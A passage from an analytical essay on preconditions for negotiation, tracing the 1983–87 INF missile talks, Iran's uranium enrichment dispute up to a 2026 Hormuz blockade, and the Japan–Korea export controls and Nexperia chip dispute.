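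The United States did not require Moscow to stop deploying missiles before negotiating. It kept preparing its own missiles and was unwilling to suspend their deployment first, but said it would continue negotiating after they arrived and would halt or reverse the deployment if the two sides agreed. An internal American paper from 1983, also in the Reagan Library, argued that the Soviets would regard any postponement as irreversible. The Soviets had reason to, since West European governments were already struggling to deploy the missiles despite mass protests and would hardly have wanted to try again. In Malhotra's terms, NATO could have met a demand for suspension only by giving up most of its leverage.

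### The second demand

On 31 May 1983 the Politburo discussed how to respond to the coming deployment. Yuri Andropov, who had succeeded Brezhnev, suggested merging the talks on missiles in Europe with the separate talks on strategic weapons, an idea he took from a speech by Brandt. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, thought this would "give us a break". Nikolai Tikhonov, the prime minister, assumed the missiles would come. The minutes, in the Wilson Center collection, show that Soviet leaders were considering broader talks six months before they walked out of the existing ones.

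By then, though, the Soviet leaders had committed themselves to leaving. On 26 October Andropov publicly threatened to end the talks if deployment began on schedule. The first cruise missiles reached Britain in mid-November, and on 22 November the West German parliament approved the Pershings. The Soviet delegation left the next day. American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* argues that after such a threat the leadership had to leave or lose its credibility. Kvitsinsky told reporters only that the round was over and that there was no date for another.

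Andropov (1983), in *Statement of Y.V. Andropov*, was harsher. He declared further participation in the talks "impossible", ended the freeze on Soviet deployments, and promised new missiles in East Germany, in Czechoslovakia and at sea. He would return to the talks if NATO showed that it was ready to go back to the situation before deployment began. The Soviet Union would then do the same, and its earlier offers would be valid again.

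The new demand moved the baseline by almost four years, from the situation before December 1979 to the situation before November 1983. All the SS-20s deployed in between now counted as part of the status quo. NATO would have had to remove its missiles before talks, while the Soviet Union would have kept the SS-20s unless the talks succeeded. Reagan replied that the United States had negotiated for two years while the Soviets kept deploying SS-20s (Reagan Library, 1983).

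### New talks instead of the old ones

The two governments returned to negotiations through a different subject, space weapons. In March 1983 Reagan had announced research into defences against ballistic missiles, including defences based in space, which alarmed Moscow. In June 1984 the Soviet government, by then under Konstantin Chernenko, proposed talks on space weapons. Washington wanted to discuss missiles as well, and the attempt failed. In September Reagan suggested bringing all these subjects into a single framework. He won re-election on 6 November, and on 22 November both governments announced that they would enter "new negotiations" on nuclear and space arms (Reagan Library, 1984).

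George Shultz, the US secretary of state, and Gromyko settled the format of the talks in Geneva on 7 and 8 January 1985. One group would discuss strategic weapons, another intermediate-range missiles and a third space. They agreed in a joint statement, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, that the talks would cover "a complex of questions concerning space and nuclear arms", which the two sides would resolve "in their interrelationship".

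Formally, then, the talks that Andropov had called impossible did not resume. The Los Angeles Times (1985) noted that the Soviets never mentioned their earlier insistence on removing the American missiles first. A Foreign Ministry spokesman denied that Moscow had reversed itself. The wording closely followed a statement Gromyko had made on arriving in Geneva, which helped because he could present the result as his own. When the Soviet team returned for the opening in March, its leader repeated the formula almost word for word, according to Papers Past's *Moscow team arrives for Geneva parley*.

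Western diplomats said privately that the Kremlin had accepted the outline of an American plan. But Moscow had gained more than a new name for the talks. The word "interrelationship" gave it grounds to hold up a missile agreement until Washington limited its work on space defences. Moscow had replaced its precondition for attending with a linkage it could pursue during the talks.

The talks opened on 12 March 1985, more than fifteen months after the walkout. Both sides had gone on deploying in the meantime.

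| | Soviet SS-20s deployed | American Pershing IIs and cruise missiles deployed in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Talks stop, November 1983 | About 360 | The first few, not yet operational |
| Talks restart, March 1985 | About 400 | More than 100 |
| Treaty signed, December 1987 | 405 | 429 |

The 1987 figures come from data the two governments exchanged with the treaty, and the earlier Soviet figures are Western estimates. The missiles were not equivalent, since each SS-20 carried three warheads and each American missile carried one. The Soviet Union also had SS-4s, 65 of which were still deployed in 1987.

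Mikhail Gorbachev succeeded Chernenko the day before the talks opened. He kept missiles tied to space defences until February 1987, then offered a separate agreement on missiles. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December. It banned both countries' land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres and let each side's inspectors watch the other destroy them. The United States gave up 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, according to *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), from ADST's oral-history archive of American diplomats. These totals include missiles in storage and shorter-range ones, some of which Moscow had sent to East Germany and Czechoslovakia in response to the Pershings.

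Moscow obtained the removal of American missiles it had demanded in 1983, but through an agreement that required it to give up its SS-20s. This was close to the zero option Brezhnev had ridiculed. NATO obtained the reversal of the Soviet build-up without ever making it a condition for talks.

### The missiles or the new leader

Many American officials believed that the deployment had made the treaty possible. Kieninger, a historian of Shultz's diplomacy, writes that Shultz thought an arms build-up had to come before a treaty, because Moscow would not otherwise give up its advantage. Soviet evidence supports this too. Savranskaya and Blanton quote Gorbachev, at a meeting to prepare for a summit, describing the Pershing IIs as "a gun pressed to our temple". Soviet commanders feared that these missiles could kill the country's leaders before they had time to react. American specialists thought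 the Pershings lacked the range and accuracy to do this, but the Soviets did not believe them. Gorbachev therefore had a strong reason to make concessions to get the deployed missiles removed, whereas Brezhnev had refused to make concessions to stop a deployment that was only planned.

However, the first American missiles made Moscow add to its arsenal. Anatoly Dobrynin, its ambassador in Washington, wrote later that Reagan's belligerence had "backfired". That fairly describes 1984, but only about a fifth of the planned missiles had arrived by the time talks restarted, so the full deployment could still have influenced Gorbachev later.

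Those who credit Gorbachev can point to how unequal the treaty was. Earlier Soviet leaders had insisted on numerical equality, especially in reductions, but Gorbachev agreed to destroy over twice as many missiles as the Americans. He thought the arms race was dangerous and was ruining the Soviet economy. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary in January 1986 that Gorbachev seemed to have decided to end the arms race at all costs, believing that nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced that he would cut the armed forces by half a million without asking for anything in return. A leader willing to do that might have given up the SS-20s even if NATO had never deployed its missiles.

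Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev and his colleagues on the General Staff, rather than reformers, drafted Gorbachev's first big proposal. In January 1986 he called for the abolition of all nuclear weapons by 2000, starting with cuts that included both sides' intermediate-range missiles in Europe. Soviet military studies had concluded by the early 1970s that an army could not advance across a radioactive Europe, but ageing political leaders had kept this conclusion out of official policy. Savranskaya and Blanton also think the plan was meant to get rid of the Pershing II while leaving the Soviet army with its superiority in conventional forces. So the deployment gave the generals a reason to want a deal, and Gorbachev was willing to concede far more for one than they had intended. It is hard to say which mattered more because the General Staff's archives are still closed.

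Moscow dropped its second precondition in January 1985, when Chernenko was still in power, so Gorbachev's leadership cannot explain the change. The Los Angeles Times, in *Long Road Ahead, Shultz Cautions on Arms Talks*, credited Reagan's re-election and his space research. After the election, Moscow could no longer hope to wait for a more accommodating president, and the space research was a new American programme that it wanted to stop.

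If deployment made the treaty possible, NATO was right to refuse both Soviet demands, because reversing first would have given Moscow, without any concession, what it later gave up its SS-20s to get. If the change of Soviet leader made the treaty possible, the walkout probably made less difference to the outcome, since Andropov and Chernenko were unlikely to offer such terms whether or not talks continued. Either way, Moscow's refusal to negotiate removed no missiles, and more than 100 arrived while it stayed away. Two years of talks had not prevented deployment either, so the case is stronger evidence against waiting for a reversal than for the effectiveness of talks.

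NATO responded to Soviet missile deployments by deploying its own missiles, and the two sides then agreed to give up both, much as India made a gain of its own at Pangong lake and then traded it. This worked because each side could destroy its missiles in front of the other's inspectors, which no developer could do with a published AI model.

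## Iran's uranium enrichment, 2003 to 2026

For most of the decade after 2003, Western governments wanted Iran to stop enriching uranium before or during talks on its nuclear programme. Iran agreed at first and later refused. NATO had asked less of the Soviet Union, letting it keep deploying missiles while the two sides negotiated.

Only about 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that splits easily and releases energy. Enriching uranium means raising that share. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Because one machine enriches the gas only slightly, engineers connect many of them in cascades. Iran's first cascades had 164 machines each. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and a bomb needs about 90 per cent,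 but most of the work comes early. If no uranium-235 is lost, an operator who starts with 1,000 atoms reaches 4 per cent by removing 825 of the others, 20 per cent by removing another 140, and about 90 per cent by removing 27 more. A country can switch off its centrifuges and dilute its uranium, but its engineers will still know how to enrich.

### The suspensions of 2003 and 2004

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that monitors nuclear sites, visited in February 2003. They found about 160 centrifuges in a pilot plant, and underground halls designed for more than 50,000. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid enrichment for peaceful purposes, but Iran had failed to report nuclear work it was required to declare. By summer American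 troops occupied neighbouring Iraq, and the United States wanted to take Iran's case to the UN Security Council.

The foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany flew to Tehran in October 2003. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment voluntarily, and the ministers promised easier access to modern technology once Iran had resolved their concerns. Iran also expected them to keep its case out of the Security Council. But the two sides had not agreed on what the suspension covered. Iran kept making centrifuge parts, promised in February 2004 to stop, and started again that summer after the IAEA's board criticised it.

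The Paris Agreement of November 2004 was more precise. Iran agreed not to make, import, assemble, install or test centrifuges, and to stop conversion, the process that turns uranium concentrate into the gas that centrifuges enrich. The Europeans accepted that this suspension was voluntary and not a legal duty. Iran would maintain it while the two sides negotiated a long-term settlement, from which Iran expected trade, technology and commitments on its security.

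Iran also expected to enrich again eventually. It had promised "objective guarantees" that its programme was peaceful, and its negotiators took this to mean inspections and limits on the plant. The Europeans thought the only adequate guarantee was for Iran not to enrich at all. In March 2005 Iran proposed to begin with 3,000 centrifuges under inspection and expand later. The Europeans didn't take up the proposal, and they postponed their own offer until after Iran's presidential election in June.

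On 5 August 2005, Britain, France and Germany offered trade and help with power reactors if Iran gave a binding promise not to make its own nuclear fuel. Iran rejected the offer and restarted uranium conversion three days later. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, a hardliner, had just become president, but Iran had told the IAEA of its plan on 1 August, before he took office. Iran resumed enrichment in February 2006, after the IAEA's board voted to report it to the Security Council.

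Iran had enriched no uranium for more than two years, which was a real gain for the Europeans. They had little reason to hurry, because every month of talks extended the suspension. Hassan Rouhani, Iran's chief negotiator, later said that Iran had also used this time to install equipment at its conversion plant in Isfahan.

### Suspension first

In May 2006 Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, offered to join the European talks once Iran had verifiably suspended enrichment again. In July the Security Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment by the end of August, with only Qatar voting against. In December the Council unanimously imposed sanctions. To allow negotiations, it offered to suspend them for as long as Iran suspended enrichment.

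Iran said it would discuss its programme but would not suspend enrichment first. Although the proposed trade looked even, since each side could resume what it had suspended, Iran had already tried suspending enrichment during talks and thought it had received almost nothing in return.

European diplomats kept meeting the Iranians anyway. In 2008 the six governments dealing with Iran (Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States) proposed a "freeze for freeze", under which Iran would add no centrifuges for six weeks and they would seek no new sanctions. This standstill was meant to lead to a suspension and full negotiations. William Burns, a senior American diplomat, attended a meeting about it in Geneva that July although Iran was still enriching. Iran gave no clear answer. In April 2009 President Barack Obama's administration said the United States would attend future talks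 without a suspension, though the Security Council's demand for one remained in force.

IAEA reports show how much Iran gained in these years. Each weight is for uranium in gas form and includes all that Iran had made by that date.

| IAEA report | Centrifuges installed | Enriched to under 5 per cent | Enriched to about 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2006 | 164 | Almost none | None |
| February 2009 | About 5,500 | About 1,000 kg | None |
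| November 2012 | About 13,200 | About 7,600 kg | About 230 kg |
| November 2013 | About 19,100 | About 10,400 kg | About 410 kg |

Iran fed some of its less enriched uranium back into centrifuges to enrich it to 20 per cent, and converted some of its output to other forms. In November 2013 it still had about 7,150 kg of the less enriched uranium and just under 200 kg of the 20 per cent uranium in gas form.

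The wording of the demand barely changed, but each year Iran would have had to give up more to comply. In mid-2006 it could have complied by switching off one cascade, but by late 2012 it would have had to stop nearly 10,000 running centrifuges.

Delay also spoiled a smaller deal. In October 2009 the six governments proposed that Iran send 1,200 kg of its uranium abroad and receive fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. That was about three-quarters of its stock, and the remainder would have been too little for a bomb. Iran agreed in principle, then backed away after politicians at home objected. In May 2010 Brazil and Turkey persuaded Iran to offer the same 1,200 kg, but the United States turned the offer down. By then this amount was only half the stock, and Iran had begun enriching to 20 per cent.

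### A cap instead of a halt

Burns later wrote that at a secret meeting in Oman in March 2013, he told Iranian officials that the United States might accept a limited enrichment programme under strict constraints. Rouhani won Iran's presidential election in June, and on 24 November Iran and the six governments signed an interim deal, the Joint Plan of Action.

Iran could go on enriching uranium to 5 per cent while it negotiated with the six governments. It stopped enriching above that level, agreed to install no more centrifuges and did not start those it had installed but not yet used. It diluted half of its gas enriched to 20 per cent and converted the rest to oxide, which is harder to enrich further. Inspectors could visit Natanz and the underground plant at Fordow daily. In return, Iran received $4.2 billion of its frozen oil revenue in instalments and some relief from sanctions, and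 the six governments promised not to impose new nuclear-related sanctions.

Under the deal, Iran stopped adding centrifuges and partly reversed its build-up of the most dangerous material, uranium enriched to 20 per cent. By July 2014 it had none of this uranium left in gas form. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, called the deal a "historic mistake" because Iran kept its centrifuges while the sanctions began to weaken. But Iran got only a small part of the sanctions relief it wanted, so it still had a reason to negotiate.

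The larger reversal came after the agreement of July 2015. Iran cut its installed centrifuges to 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium, and shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia. It could keep only 300 kg, enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent. The limit on centrifuges would last ten years and the limit on the stock fifteen. Iran stored the surplus machines under IAEA seal and did not have to destroy them. Most major sanctions ended in January 2016, after inspectors had confirmed these steps. Iran therefore made the physical reversal before it received sanctions relief, but it already had an agreement on what it would get in return.

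### Did the precondition let the programme grow?

Critics of the precondition can point out that Iran asked to start with 3,000 centrifuges in 2005 and ended up with twice as many in 2015, after ten years of sanctions. If the six governments had accepted a cap in 2006, they could have set it before Iran's engineers learned to run thousands of machines together. But Iran had described the 3,000 as the first stage of a much larger plant, and nobody knows whether it would have stopped at that number.

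The dates weaken the criticism further. By February 2009, shortly before Washington dropped its condition for attending talks, Iran had installed fewer than a third of the centrifuges it had in late 2013 and had produced about a tenth of the enriched uranium it had produced by then. Most of the growth therefore came while American officials were willing to meet. Iran had also rejected the freeze offered in 2008 and was secretly building Fordow, which Western leaders revealed in September 2009. This supports the reply that Iran would have expanded anyway, although the Security Council was still demanding suspension and Iran may not have believed that the Americans would accept anything less.

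The suspensions of 2003–05 are evidence against that reply. Iran's leaders were willing to pause enrichment when they feared the Security Council and hoped for a good offer. Their successors had less to fear, since American troops were tied down in Iraq and rising oil prices made sanctions easier to bear.

Supporters of the pressure argue that sanctions needed time to work. A European oil embargo took effect in July 2012, alongside American penalties for foreign banks that handled Iran's oil payments. Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to little more than 1 million in 2013, its currency lost more than half its value, and Rouhani campaigned on getting the sanctions lifted. In 2006, Iran would probably not have accepted the terms it agreed to in 2013. The Security Council's demand helped build that pressure by giving reluctant governments a legal reason to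 join.

The six governments could have sought sanctions while American officials attended talks, as they did from 2009, so the American refusal to attend was less useful than the legal demand. The United States stayed away until 2008 and lost time while Iran added centrifuges, which is the drawback of refusing talks when a rival's gain is growing. It's harder to argue that earlier American attendance would have produced a deal, since four more years of meetings brought none until both the sanctions and the American position on enrichment had changed.

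### Who returns first

President Trump withdrew from the 2015 agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. A year later Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits. When Joe Biden became president in 2021, each government wanted the other to comply first. Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, said the United States had to lift all its sanctions before Iran would return to the limits, and Biden said he would not lift them just to get Iran to negotiate. In April they began indirect talks in Vienna anyway. One group of experts listed the sanctions to lift, and another listed the nuclear steps to reverse. The two governments never agreed on a full return to the agreement.

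Iran was still enriching uranium when it opened talks with Trump's second administration in April 2025. Washington came to demand that Iran end all enrichment, but as a term of the final agreement rather than a precondition for talks. On 13 June, two days before the sixth round of talks, Israel attacked Iran, and on 22 June American aircraft bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the attacks began, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

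After the strikes, Iran set the preconditions. Majid Takht-Ravanchi, a deputy foreign minister, told the BBC that Washington had to rule out more strikes if it wanted talks. Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister, told the Financial Times in July that it also had to compensate Iran for the damage. The strikes could not be undone, so Iran asked for a promise not to repeat them and for compensation instead.

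In August, Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring the old UN sanctions, but offered to delay it if Iran resumed talks with Washington, let inspectors return and accounted for its enriched uranium. Iran did not satisfy the three governments, and the sanctions came back in late September, along with the Security Council's demand that Iran suspend enrichment. Russia and China disputed that this was legal. By then the demand had little practical effect. Araghchi said in November that Iran was not enriching because its plants had been attacked. The bombing had stopped enrichment after the demand had failed to, but inspectors could no longer check where the uranium was.

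### The blockade and the strait

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed Khamenei. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil normally passes. A ceasefire on 8 April included a promise to reopen the strait, but Iran kept restricting ships. On 13 April, after talks in Islamabad failed, the US Navy began stopping ships travelling to or from Iranian ports. Each government now wanted the other to lift its restrictions on shipping.

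On 17 April, Iran declared the Strait of Hormuz open to commercial ships for as long as a truce in Lebanon lasted. Washington kept up its blockade, and Iran closed the strait again the next day. Iran then refused ceasefire talks until the blockade ended. By early May it had dropped this precondition and proposed that both sides act at the same time, according to IBTimes UK's *Strait Blockade Yields Result as Iran Adjusts Hormuz Demands*, which relied on a Wall Street Journal report. Iran also offered to leave the nuclear dispute until later.

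The two presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June. According to Geo News' *Text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding released by US* (2026), the United States would start removing the blockade immediately and finish within 30 days, in proportion to the recovery of shipping. It would also allow Iranian oil exports and release frozen funds. Iran would use its "best efforts" to let commercial ships pass safely, and would have 30 days to clear mines and other obstacles. Talks on a final deal would begin only when both sides had started on these steps. The parties had therefore kept a precondition, but it applied to both of them and did not require either to finish before talks began.

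Iran and the United States agreed that, until there was a final deal, Iran would keep its nuclear programme as it was, and the United States would impose no new sanctions and send no more forces to the region. The talks would cover enrichment and the existing uranium stock, and would last no more than 60 days unless both sides extended them. Twenty years after Rice's offer, the United States was ready to negotiate without a formal suspension of enrichment, though by then it had bombed Iran's main plants.

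The United States carried out its main step within a day, announcing the end of the blockade on 18 June. Clarke notes in *US confirms it has lifted naval blockade of Iran* that three Iranian tankers had already got through the previous night. American warships stayed nearby, so Washington could easily resume the blockade. Iran's step was bound to take longer because mines take time to clear and shipowners wanted proof that the route was safe. On 9 July only 22 ships crossed the strait, compared with 147 on the day before the war, according to KIOS's *The U.S. puts a blockade back on Iran* (2026).

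Low traffic alone did not show that Iran had broken its promise, but Iran also insisted that ships get its permission and follow its routes, and it attacked some that did not. The memorandum had left room for this dispute. In the American text, Iran "will make arrangements" for safe passage, and Iran's chief negotiator cited this wording to support Iran's control of the strait. Michael Singh of the Washington Institute, an American think tank, told NPR that the wording favoured Iran. The English version of Iran's text in Sio (2026), *FACTBOX - Iran releases 14-point draft agreement outlining US deal*, has Iran making its "utmost efforts" and doesn't mention arrangements, though the difference may be due to translation. When the United States urged ships to use a route along the coast of Oman, Iran called this a breach.

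Fighting resumed on 8 July. Iran announced that weekend that it was closing the Strait of Hormuz, and Trump responded by reinstating the blockade (MarineLink, *Trump Reinstates Hormuz Blockade After New Clashes With Iran*, 2026). The blockade took effect on 14 July, after a 26-day break. American officials told ABC News that the administration had lost its resolve to save the deal once it became clear that Iran would not give up control of the strait (*Trump's Strait of Hormuz blockade erases the last concession to Iran*, 2026).

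Iran then increased its demands. In August the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council said that before the strait could fully reopen, Washington had to lift the blockade and sanctions, release Iran's money, pay reparations and withdraw its forces from around Iran. He also wanted an end to threats against Iran and attacks on its allies, according to Gulf News' *Will Trump meet Iran’s latest price to reopen Strait of Hormuz?*. In the spring Iran had been ready to reopen the strait in return for an end to the blockade alone, at least as a first stage.

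Negotiators discussed a phased exchange in New York in September. Diplomats and officials told Reuters that neither side wanted to give up its leverage first (MarineLink, *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade*, 2026). Iran offered a seven-day plan in which Washington would act first. A White House official said that Trump was open to talks but did not need them, because the blockade and sanctions had put the United States in a strong position (MacDonald, *US, Iran explore phased deal to reopen Strait of Hormuz, lift blockade*).

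By November mediators had helped to shorten the plan to two days. The United States would meet its commitments on the first day, and Iran would open the strait and start talks on the second. Araghchi said the interval could be as short as two hours, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran keeps plan to reopen the Strait of Hormuz on the table*. Washington would risk little by lifting its blockade first, since it could restore it the same day. But Iran also wants its frozen funds, which the United States could not recover once Iran had spent them. One Iranian account adds the withdrawal of American forces and compensation to the first day's demands (Albeu, *Iran offers to reopen the Strait of Hormuz within 48 hours*), and neither could happen in a day. Washington also rejects Iran's claim to control the strait, and even a brief reopening on Iran's terms might look like acceptance of that claim.

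At the end of November the United States had not publicly accepted the plan, and its blockade continued. Shipping through the strait in the week to 18 November was about 65 per cent below its prewar level. Qatar and Pakistan were still carrying messages between the United States and Iran. Iran still refused to begin talks on a final agreement, which would cover its enriched uranium, until the United States had acted.

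## Semiconductor supplies: Japan and South Korea, and Nexperia

In 2023 Japan and South Korea lifted the trade measures they had imposed on each other, in steps that took about four and a half months. Iran and the United States were still discussing an exchange of this kind at the end of November 2026. The most damaging measures between Japan and South Korea covered materials for making chips and screens, and by then Korean companies had spent years learning to do without some of the Japanese supplies. In a later dispute, over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, the Dutch government suspended its measure after only seven weeks, but a year later the number of lawsuits was still growing.

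### Japan's controls of 2019

In October 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Nippon Steel to pay 100 million won (about $88,000 at the time) for each of four Koreans forced to work for its predecessor during the Second World War. Japan considered such claims closed by a 1965 treaty, under which it had given South Korea $500 million in grants and loans. South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, said he had to respect the decision.

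On 1 July 2019 Japan's trade ministry announced new controls on exports of three materials to South Korea: photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that chipmakers use to print circuits; hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans the silicon; and fluorinated polyimide, a film for flexible screens. By common estimates Japanese firms made about 70 per cent of the world's high-purity hydrogen fluoride and 90 per cent of the other two. Exporters had been able to ship the materials under general licences lasting three years, but from 4 July they needed a separate licence for each contract, which could take 90 days. In late August Japan also took South Korea off its list of trusted destinations, so hundreds of other goods might need individual licences.

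The ministry blamed lax Korean export controls and a loss of trust. It also mentioned the labour dispute in its announcement, though the government later denied that it was retaliating.

Seoul demanded a return to the position before 1 July but asked to meet without waiting for it. Japan was the reluctant party. When Korean officials came to Tokyo on 12 July, Japanese officials insisted that the meeting was to explain the controls, not to negotiate over them.

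### The complaint and the intelligence pact

South Korea removed Japan from its own list of trusted partners in September 2019 and filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The complaint gave it little leverage because such cases take years. From that December, the WTO's appeals body also had too few members to hear appeals, so a government that lost a case could block the ruling by appealing.

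Seoul's other lever was GSOMIA, a 2016 pact under which the two countries shared military intelligence, mainly about North Korea. In August 2019 Seoul announced that it would let the pact lapse in November. Prime Minister Lee Nak-yon said the government could reconsider if Japan withdrew its measures. But the United States valued the pact at least as much as Japan did, and American officials directed their pressure at Seoul.

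On 22 November, six hours before the pact was due to end, South Korea suspended its notice of termination and paused the WTO complaint. In return, Japan agreed to resume talks between export-control officials but did not lift the controls. South Korea, which had demanded their reversal, had therefore made a concession only to get talks. It limited that concession by keeping the right to end the pact at any time.

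In December Japan eased the licensing of photoresists, four days before Moon met the Japanese prime minister, Abe Shinzo. Moon's office called this progress but not a fundamental solution. Over the following months South Korea addressed the weaknesses Japan had criticized by tightening its export-control law and hiring more inspectors. It then asked Japan to state its position by the end of May 2020. Japan kept the controls, and South Korea revived its complaint. If poor Korean supervision had been Japan's only concern, these reforms should have led Japan to ease the controls further.

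### The exchange of 2023

Yoon Suk Yeol, who became president in May 2022, wanted closer relations with Japan. On 6 March 2023 his government announced that a Korean foundation would pay the people who had won the labour cases, using donations from Korean companies. The court's judgments stood, but the Japanese companies would not have to pay. The two governments then dismantled their trade measures.

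| Date in 2023 | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Announces the compensation plan and pauses its WTO complaint | Agrees to talks on the export controls |
| 16 March | Promises to withdraw the complaint | Promises to lift the controls on the three materials |
| 21 March | Withdraws its notice ending the intelligence pact | |
| 23 March | Withdraws the complaint | Lifts the controls on the three materials |
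| 24 April | Puts Japan back on its trusted list | |
| 21 July | | Puts South Korea back on its trusted list |

Only the exchange of 23 March was simultaneous. South Korea restored Japan to its list almost three months before Japan restored South Korea, but the risk was small because South Korea could have removed Japan again.

The compensation plan was the larger concession and the harder one to reverse, since the foundation could not expect people in their nineties to return the money. In a Gallup Korea poll that week, 59 per cent of respondents opposed the plan. All three surviving plaintiffs at first refused the payments. Japan reaffirmed its earlier apologies but offered no new one. Its trade ministry said it was lifting the controls because Korean supervision had improved, which allowed it to avoid admitting any connection with the labour cases.

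Japan kept its measures until Seoul offered a way round the judgments, which can be read as a success for Japan. But Yoon had other reasons for wanting the rapprochement, including North Korea's missiles and his alliance with Washington. By 2023 the controls were also doing South Korea much less harm than Japan might have hoped.

### How much harm the controls did

Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell to zero in August 2019. But the big Korean chipmakers had stocks, and Japan granted its first licences for photoresists that month. Neither Samsung nor SK Hynix reported halting production for lack of materials.

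Korean chip exports fell from about $127 billion in 2018 to $94 billion in 2019, but the decline began when memory prices collapsed in December 2018, seven months before the controls. By 2022 exports had recovered to $129 billion, with the controls still in force. The controls did not cripple the industry, though they may have raised costs in ways these totals don't show.

Korean firms replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride fastest. Soulbrain expanded its output of the liquid form, and SK Materials began mass-producing the gas in 2020. Korean imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan fell from about $67 million in 2018 to $8 million in 2022. But Korean refiners buy much of their raw material from China, so part of Korea's dependence shifted from Japan to China.

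Photoresists were harder to replace, because a chipmaker has to test a new one for months before using it on expensive wafers. Japan's share of Korean photoresist imports fell only from about 93 to 77 per cent. Some of the new supply came from Japanese companies. Samsung bought from a Belgian plant partly owned by JSR, a Japanese firm, while Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Sumitomo Chemical expanded production inside South Korea. These companies kept their customers, but Japan's trade ministry lost some of its power to cut off those customers' supply.

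### The Dutch order and the Chinese ban

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips that control electric current in cars and household goods. Many cost only a few cents. The Chinese electronics group Wingtech has owned it since 2019. Until the dispute, Nexperia made most of its wafers, the silicon discs that hold the chips, in Europe and sent about 70 per cent of them to Dongguan in southern China for cutting and packaging.

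On 30 September 2025 Vincent Karremans, the Dutch economy minister, took powers over Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that no minister had used the act since it came into force in 1952. Nexperia could not change its assets, intellectual property, activities or staff for a year. Karremans could also block or reverse decisions that might harm the company or Europe's chip supply (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). Dutch officials believed that Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and Wingtech's founder, was improperly moving money and technology abroad.

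A week later the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears company disputes, suspended Zhang. It also put the votes attached to Wingtech's shares under independent management, as Evertiq's *Nexperia CEO suspended after Dutch intervention, China exports blocked* (2025) reported, so Wingtech still owned Nexperia but could no longer run it.

China had already halted exports of finished chips from Nexperia's Chinese plants on 4 October. Honda had to stop making some cars and Mercedes-Benz looked for other suppliers, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. Carmakers could not simply switch to another cheap chip, because they too test components before using them. Nexperia then began to split. Its Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to its Dongguan plant, and the two sides accused each other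 of ignoring their obligations.

Beijing relaxed the ban after Trump and Xi agreed their trade truce at the end of October. It wanted the Dutch order revoked, but did not make that a condition for meeting. Zhong (2025) reported in *Dutch govt urged to resolve chip row* that by 13 November China had agreed to receive Dutch officials while the order was still in force. The two sides held two rounds of talks in Beijing on 18 and 19 November.

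### A suspension that changed little

On 19 November Karremans suspended the order. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), he called the suspension "a constructive step" and welcomed what China had done to restore supplies. MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, called it "a first step in the right direction" but still wanted the order completely withdrawn, and described the court ruling as a "key obstacle". A month later the ministry again demanded immediate revocation, according to Xinhua's *China urges Netherlands to revoke administrative order concerning Nexperia* (2025).

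Even revoking the order would not have given Wingtech back control of Nexperia. Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn’t Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov’t Lifting Order* reported that the court's measures were still in force, and Karremans had no power to lift them. Chinese officials maintained that his ministry had pushed for the ruling. Their suspicion is understandable, since the minister and the court acted within eight days of each other over the same executive. However, members of Nexperia's own board had brought the case, and the court states in Rechtspraak's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* that the minister's order played no part in its decision.

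That decision, on 11 February 2026, kept Zhang suspended and ordered an investigation into how he had run the company. The judges cited a badly handled conflict of interest and signs that he had changed strategy without consulting colleagues when he expected sanctions. They had not yet decided whether he had mismanaged the company.

Wingtech had meanwhile invited the court's appointees to talks. In a statement quoted by The Edge Singapore, it called the return of its control over Nexperia the "core prerequisite" for resolving the dispute. That made the return of control a term of the settlement rather than a condition for meeting.

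### Two courts

In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its executives in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion. Nexperia (2026) replied that the lawsuit was not constructive and that it had repeatedly invited Wingtech's leaders to talk. In July the Dutch and Chinese trade ministers agreed to help the companies resolve the dispute through consultation, according to Xinhua's *China, Netherlands agree to help firms resolve Nexperia dispute* (2026). In August the Dongguan court froze up to 2.14 billion yuan of assets, including Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese businesses, until 2029. The Standard's *Chinese court freezes 2.14 bln yuan of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case* observed that this gave Wingtech new leverage without changing who ran the company.

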